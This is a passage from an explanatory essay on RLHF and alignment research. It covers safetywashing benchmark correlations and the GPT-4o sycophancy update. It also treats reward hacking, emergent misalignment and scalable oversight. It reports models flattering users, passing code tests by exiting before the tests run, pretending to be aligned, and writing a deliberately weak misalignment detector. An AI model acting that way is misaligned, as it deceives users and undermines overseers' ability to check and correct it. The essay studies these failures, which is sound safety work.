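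Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, for example, that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences about summaries or code "can amount to making models more generally intelligent". They ask researchers to measure a method's effects on both a safety goal and general capabilities, and to show that it improves the balance between them. Ideally, the method would not change general capabilities. They suggest modelling more lasting values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks.

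Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for others to build the stronger models. This reply is weaker against Christiano's case for building RLHF early, because waiting for someone else's stronger model would not have tested the method.

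Two years later Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group that applied the idea to existing benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by those weights:

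capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B Instruct, for instance, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

In the last step, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They had arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The correlation is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. The researchers then repeated the calculation using estimates of the computation used to train each model instead of its capabilities score.

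| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
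| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get around its refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA, which OpenAI had used to evaluate InstructGPT, and MT-Bench correlate with general capabilities more strongly than that, and Chatbot Arena slightly less strongly. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like these mostly measure capabilities. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Sycophancy is different, because the more capable models were more sycophantic.

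The paper also includes a sharper criticism, that alignment has become "business alignment". According to this argument, developers have reduced human values to preferences, and then reduced preferences to what customers want from summaries, code completion and copy editing. The argument appears in a box of "dubious intuitive arguments", alongside opposing arguments, and isn't one of the study's findings. But Hendrycks, who wrote the boxes, had made much the same point as his own view in 2022, and the MT-Bench result fits it well.

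### What the correlations leave open

None of this shows that RLHF raises capabilities. All 26 chat models had already been fine-tuned, and they differed enormously in size and compute. More capable models can win more votes even if the training that wins votes adds nothing to their capabilities. With InstructGPT, for example, preference training led raters to prefer the smallest version to the largest GPT-3, the reverse of what a capabilities score would predict.

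A commenter on the study argued that newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety work done on them, so a correlation may partly reflect when the models were built. Choosing different models could also change the result. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, even the weapons benchmark might start to correlate positively with capabilities. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first guess at which safety problems will remain as models improve.

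Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good. They also note that if some dangerous alignment failures persist in more capable models, a benchmark that keeps improving with capabilities has failed to capture them. This makes the results harder to act on, because a high correlation could mean either that a problem is going away or that the benchmark does not measure it properly.

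The researchers did consider holding the model constant when testing a safety method, as in a before-and-after comparison. They think such rules tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular, because developers will raise their scores by whatever means is easiest. They would rather have measures that leave capabilities out by design. Their best example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split in two:

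Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, E is an average over all answers, and lower scores are better. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero, but the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its second term is 0.09, so its better score comes entirely from accuracy. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the first term alone.

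By this narrower measure, chat models had 11.5% more calibration error than base models on average. The comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training, but it suggests that turning models into assistants makes them less honest in a way that a capabilities benchmark wouldn't measure.

### Should safety researchers avoid capability gains?

Most alignment researchers don't seem to accept a strict rule against alignment research that might also advance capabilities. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reported that the researchers generally rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities work are mutually exclusive, and that they overestimated their colleagues' hostility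 to capabilities work. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later post from the same group, reports that in a sample of more than 100 grant-funded researchers, about 70% disagreed that alignment research with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities should not be done.

That is a weak test, since nearly any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika could also disagree with the statement, because they ask for a better balance and treat zero externality as the more cautious option. Roughly two thirds of the respondents also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

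The later post goes further than the survey and argues that a negative alignment tax, where a safety method also makes a model more capable, would be better than a tax of zero, which people usually think of as the best possible. Even companies with no interest in safety would then have to adopt the method to keep up. The post offers RLHF as an early and imperfect example, since every leading lab uses it, and probably not out of concern about catastrophe.

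One commenter replied that this treats usefulness and good behaviour as one thing. RLHF rewards whatever the raters like, which usually includes both. If the raters rewarded only usefulness, the model would probably become even more useful. In that case, good behaviour would still carry a positive alignment tax, hidden by the gains from the rest of the training. The post's writers answered that RLHF improves both so thoroughly that the distinction seems strained, but Anthropic's assistants trained only for helpfulness support the commenter's view.

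Another commenter distinguished how alignment work affects today's products from how hard it is to build a safe transformative AI compared with a dangerous one. RLHF could make every current model more useful while a dangerous system remained easier to build than a safe one. The writers accepted this and said they wanted to find methods that would help with both. RLHF's popularity with companies is evidence that it is profitable, but provides little evidence about whether it would keep a much more powerful system safe.

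### What to call alignment research

Outside these debates, "alignment" often just means making a model a good assistant. Askell and colleagues used their three criteria as a simple stand-in for a harder idea, the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way, and listed several questions this definition left open. Bai and colleagues called the definition pragmatic and worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". Later work does not always repeat these reservations. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of language models used for programming, introduces "LLM alignment" through the same three criteria. It treats alignment as a stage in making a product, and lists worse performance, extra development costs and a later release as possible alignment taxes.

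In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) thinks that alignment and capabilities are mainly properties of AI systems, and that the distinction gets muddled when people apply it to research. He would instead favour research that either focuses on the worst case or takes a scientific approach. Most machine-learning research tries to improve average performance, while the scientific approach aims to understand how neural networks work and not just to make them work. He grants that finding and fixing the worst behaviour of current models may or may not help with more capable ones.

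Anthropic's assistants do badly by the first standard, as Bai and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They focused on average behaviour and named worst-case behaviour as the next thing to study. But they also ran an experiment that fits the second standard rather well. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it independently with the other. The two scores agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the assistant higher than the independent one did.

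## Flattery and cheating: whether preference training fixes failures or hides them

Both of Anthropic's reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake that most of the workers made. Some critics think such shared mistakes make RLHF worse than useless for safety, because training removes only the faults that people notice.

### The argument that RLHF hides problems

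The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this case in August 2022, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so safety researchers should worry about the ways it could fail. One is that problems become invisible. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers start writing programs that fail silently, so customers are no better off and the executive no longer knows what needs fixing.

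Wentworth thinks RLHF also makes problems harder to see. People reward what looks good to them, so training favours faults that they systematically overlook. This doesn't require a clever model or any intention to deceive. His example is a simulated robot hand that learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knows of no other alignment scheme that hides problems in this way.

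The hand came from OpenAI's 2017 research on human feedback. The researchers noticed the trick and added lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which is how iterative design usually works. Wentworth is concerned about the tricks that nobody notices, which are hard to give examples of.

A commenter objected that Wentworth had treated iterative design as either working or failing. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If iterative design can work to different degrees, RLHF might improve it enough to matter, at least if developers don't overuse RLHF.

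Wentworth answered that companies would do this much without help from safety researchers, because customers complain and engineers collect the bad cases and train them away. In his view, research on RLHF would make a difference only if this ordinary effort fell just short of what was needed, which he considers very unlikely. The commenter thought such cases were common enough to matter, because early research might be what made RLHF work, or might expose its failures in time for people to develop something better. Wentworth then gave his main reason, which is that he is almost certain iterative design will fail to align AGI.

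His answer about companies also weakens his original complaint. If companies would train away visible faults even without safety researchers' work on RLHF, they would also hide the remaining faults without it, and those researchers would deserve little of the blame.

Christiano replies to this kind of argument in his defence of RLHF. He argues that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with raters who are easy to fool and have better raters check the results. He thinks this makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He also doubts that leaving superficial problems in place would force anyone to look for deeper solutions, because companies would try cruder patches first.

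### The argument that training doesn't determine goals

Yudkowsky shares Wentworth's worry about raters. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he writes that people make systematic errors and that a model which faithfully learns their ratings will learn the errors too. He also describes a problem that would remain even if raters never made a mistake. Training adjusts a system according to its outward behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Those goals may lead to very different behaviour once the system is more capable or in a new situation.

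He thinks this problem affects goals more than abilities. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training corrects the beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a system whose goal fits every training example but is wrong elsewhere. So he expects a system's capabilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the point in a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares AI models to squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct rather than because they plan for winter. It suggests that models have acquired a basic drive to flatter because training often rewarded flattery. The training data also fits two goals equally well: being helpful and getting people to say the model is helpful.

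Much of the case rests on human evolution, which Christiano has also used to warn against inferring a system's motives from its training. But he thinks selective breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders can watch the results and change what they select for. He thinks that if careful people kept breeding animals for friendliness as well as intelligence, this might keep working until the animals were well beyond current human abilities.

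Wentworth's argument implies that faults will appear where raters have blind spots. Yudkowsky's claim also allows for goals that no rater favoured, and that difference matters when looking at actual failures.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one example from Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied "That's incredibly powerful". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

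OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI did not say in its early assessment how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

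OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

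By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* discusses the incident alongside a *Financial Times* report from earlier in April that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing.

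The episode supports part of Wentworth's argument. OpenAI had added users' approval to the reward and then relied on users' approval to judge the result, so the test was prone to the same errors as the reward. But the flattery was so obvious that OpenAI, a company with ordinary commercial motives, removed it within a few days. A milder version might have lasted much longer. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to 2026 figures quoted by Willison. An automatic classifier identified the sycophancy, so the figures depend on its criteria.

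The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's separate claim. If the reward favoured agreement, the reward was at fault and OpenAI got more or less what it trained for. We can't infer from this episode what a model would pursue after training on a good reward.

### How a slight bias becomes a strong habit

A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect because reinforcement learning amplifies it. When training maximises a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, as InstructGPT's did, the ideal result has a simple form:

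π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the earlier model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the earlier model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. A reward model trained on their choices will score that answer about 0.5 higher, since σ(0.5) is about 0.62. If the penalty strength β is 0.25, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answer by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. Its weight becomes 0.3 × 7.4 = 2.2, compared with 0.7 for the correction, so the model now agrees 76% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it would agree 98% of the time.

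The result also depends on how often the earlier model agreed. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same bonus with β = 0.25 would have raised this to 7%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the more general point that a model has little sycophancy to amplify if it assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes.

They also work out which biases in the ratings cause the problem when the pressure from training is weak. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to the correcting one, the log-odds for that pair are log(p/(1 − p)). If the reward model can fit the ratings exactly, sycophancy rises when the average log-odds across pairs is above zero. The average can be below zero even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of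 ten but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Under stronger pressure, the extremes matter more, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result.

To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

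This fits the commenter's view better than Wentworth's, since the same procedure corrected flattery on most prompts and increased it on a large minority. Even so, a model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The exact share of prompts is only a rough guide, because the researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, and companies' own reward models may behave differently.

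Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the raters' bias exactly. But developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, even when it is only implied, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes rather than stop agreeing with false beliefs.

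### Cheating on programming tasks

Models can exploit automatic checks as well as human ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes training on preferences from training on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker marks the result. A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for example by returning a code that means success and exiting before the tests run. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

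In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic and Redwood Research, reported that a model that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways they had not trained it to. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their own study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

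The researchers then tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary chat requests. Afterward it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on programming tasks. Human preferences didn't cause the original cheating, which came from automatic test results. But the failed repair is close to what Wentworth feared, because anyone who judged the model by talking to it would have thought the problem was solved.

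A simpler explanation is that the repair worked only in the kind of situation it covered. The remedies that worked favour this explanation. One was RLHF on a wider variety of tasks, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. He still calls this a terrible long-term strategy, because he doesn't expect the good behaviour to extend beyond the tasks that developers thought to include. Another was to close the loopholes so that cheating didn't work. When only half of the training allowed cheating, the harm fell by about half. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help.

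The strangest remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to defy its developers in general, while a model that cheats with permission does not. Anthropic now uses this method, called inoculation prompting, when it trains Claude.

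This result supports half of Yudkowsky's claim. The reward favoured the same cheating in both cases, yet the resulting models differed greatly, so the rewarded behaviour did not determine what the model became. But Yudkowsky also says that developers have no general way to shape what a system is like inside, and here a few words in a prompt changed how the model behaved in situations far from the training tasks. An OpenAI employee who tests models for weaknesses took the study as a strong sign that alignment is solvable. Habryka disagreed, because giving a model permission to cheat doesn't stop it from cheating, and cheating matters a great deal on important tasks whose results people can't check. He added that the method doesn't address the older worry that a capable system will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

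It is uncertain how far the finding extends to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, they described the cheats to the models and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, and only two of the four then learned to use them.

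The resulting misalignment was much less consistent. In runs where models learned to cheat after reading the documents, they gave misaligned answers 6% to 13% of the time, averaged over a set of tests. Much of this came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, on which the worst run scored 65%. Training on the documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before they had practised cheating, which Anthropic had not found with its model. Combining the documents with the descriptions made the largest model less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues did not have Anthropic's models or training tasks, so these differences don't refute the original result, but they suggest that cheating leads to wider misalignment only in some models and under some conditions.

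### From RLHF to scalable oversight

OpenAI's users could tell they were being flattered, and Anthropic's researchers could find the cheating by reading the code. These checks will become less reliable as models take on work that people can't easily judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging a model's work when people can't do so unaided, and two of the main proposals build directly on RLHF.

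In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a new model with help from existing ones and train a reward model on these judgments. The new model then helps them in the next round. Both methods need a way to train a large model on a limited number of expensive human judgments, which RLHF supplied. Christiano considers both plausible ways to align systems somewhat beyond human ability.

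Wentworth doubts that debate would help where it matters most. He imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger mix gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places. However long they argue, the lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right.

Experiments so far have mostly given the judge an easier job than the lord's. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, whereas the lord has no comparable check.

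Debate has a weakness that resembles the lord's problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the bad one. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to locate the error. Their guarantee depends on the arguments holding up when some of the estimates are slightly wrong.

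Shapira and colleagues suggest that using feedback from written rules or other models instead of people could avoid the biases of human raters. That would help with sycophancy only if the judging models had not already learned from human ratings to favour answers that agree with the user.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer. In chess, the stronger player would expect to take about 91% of the points at that gap. With the best arrangement of intermediate overseers they could find, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three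 games, one of which involved finding a flaw planted in code. The rates were lower against still stronger systems.
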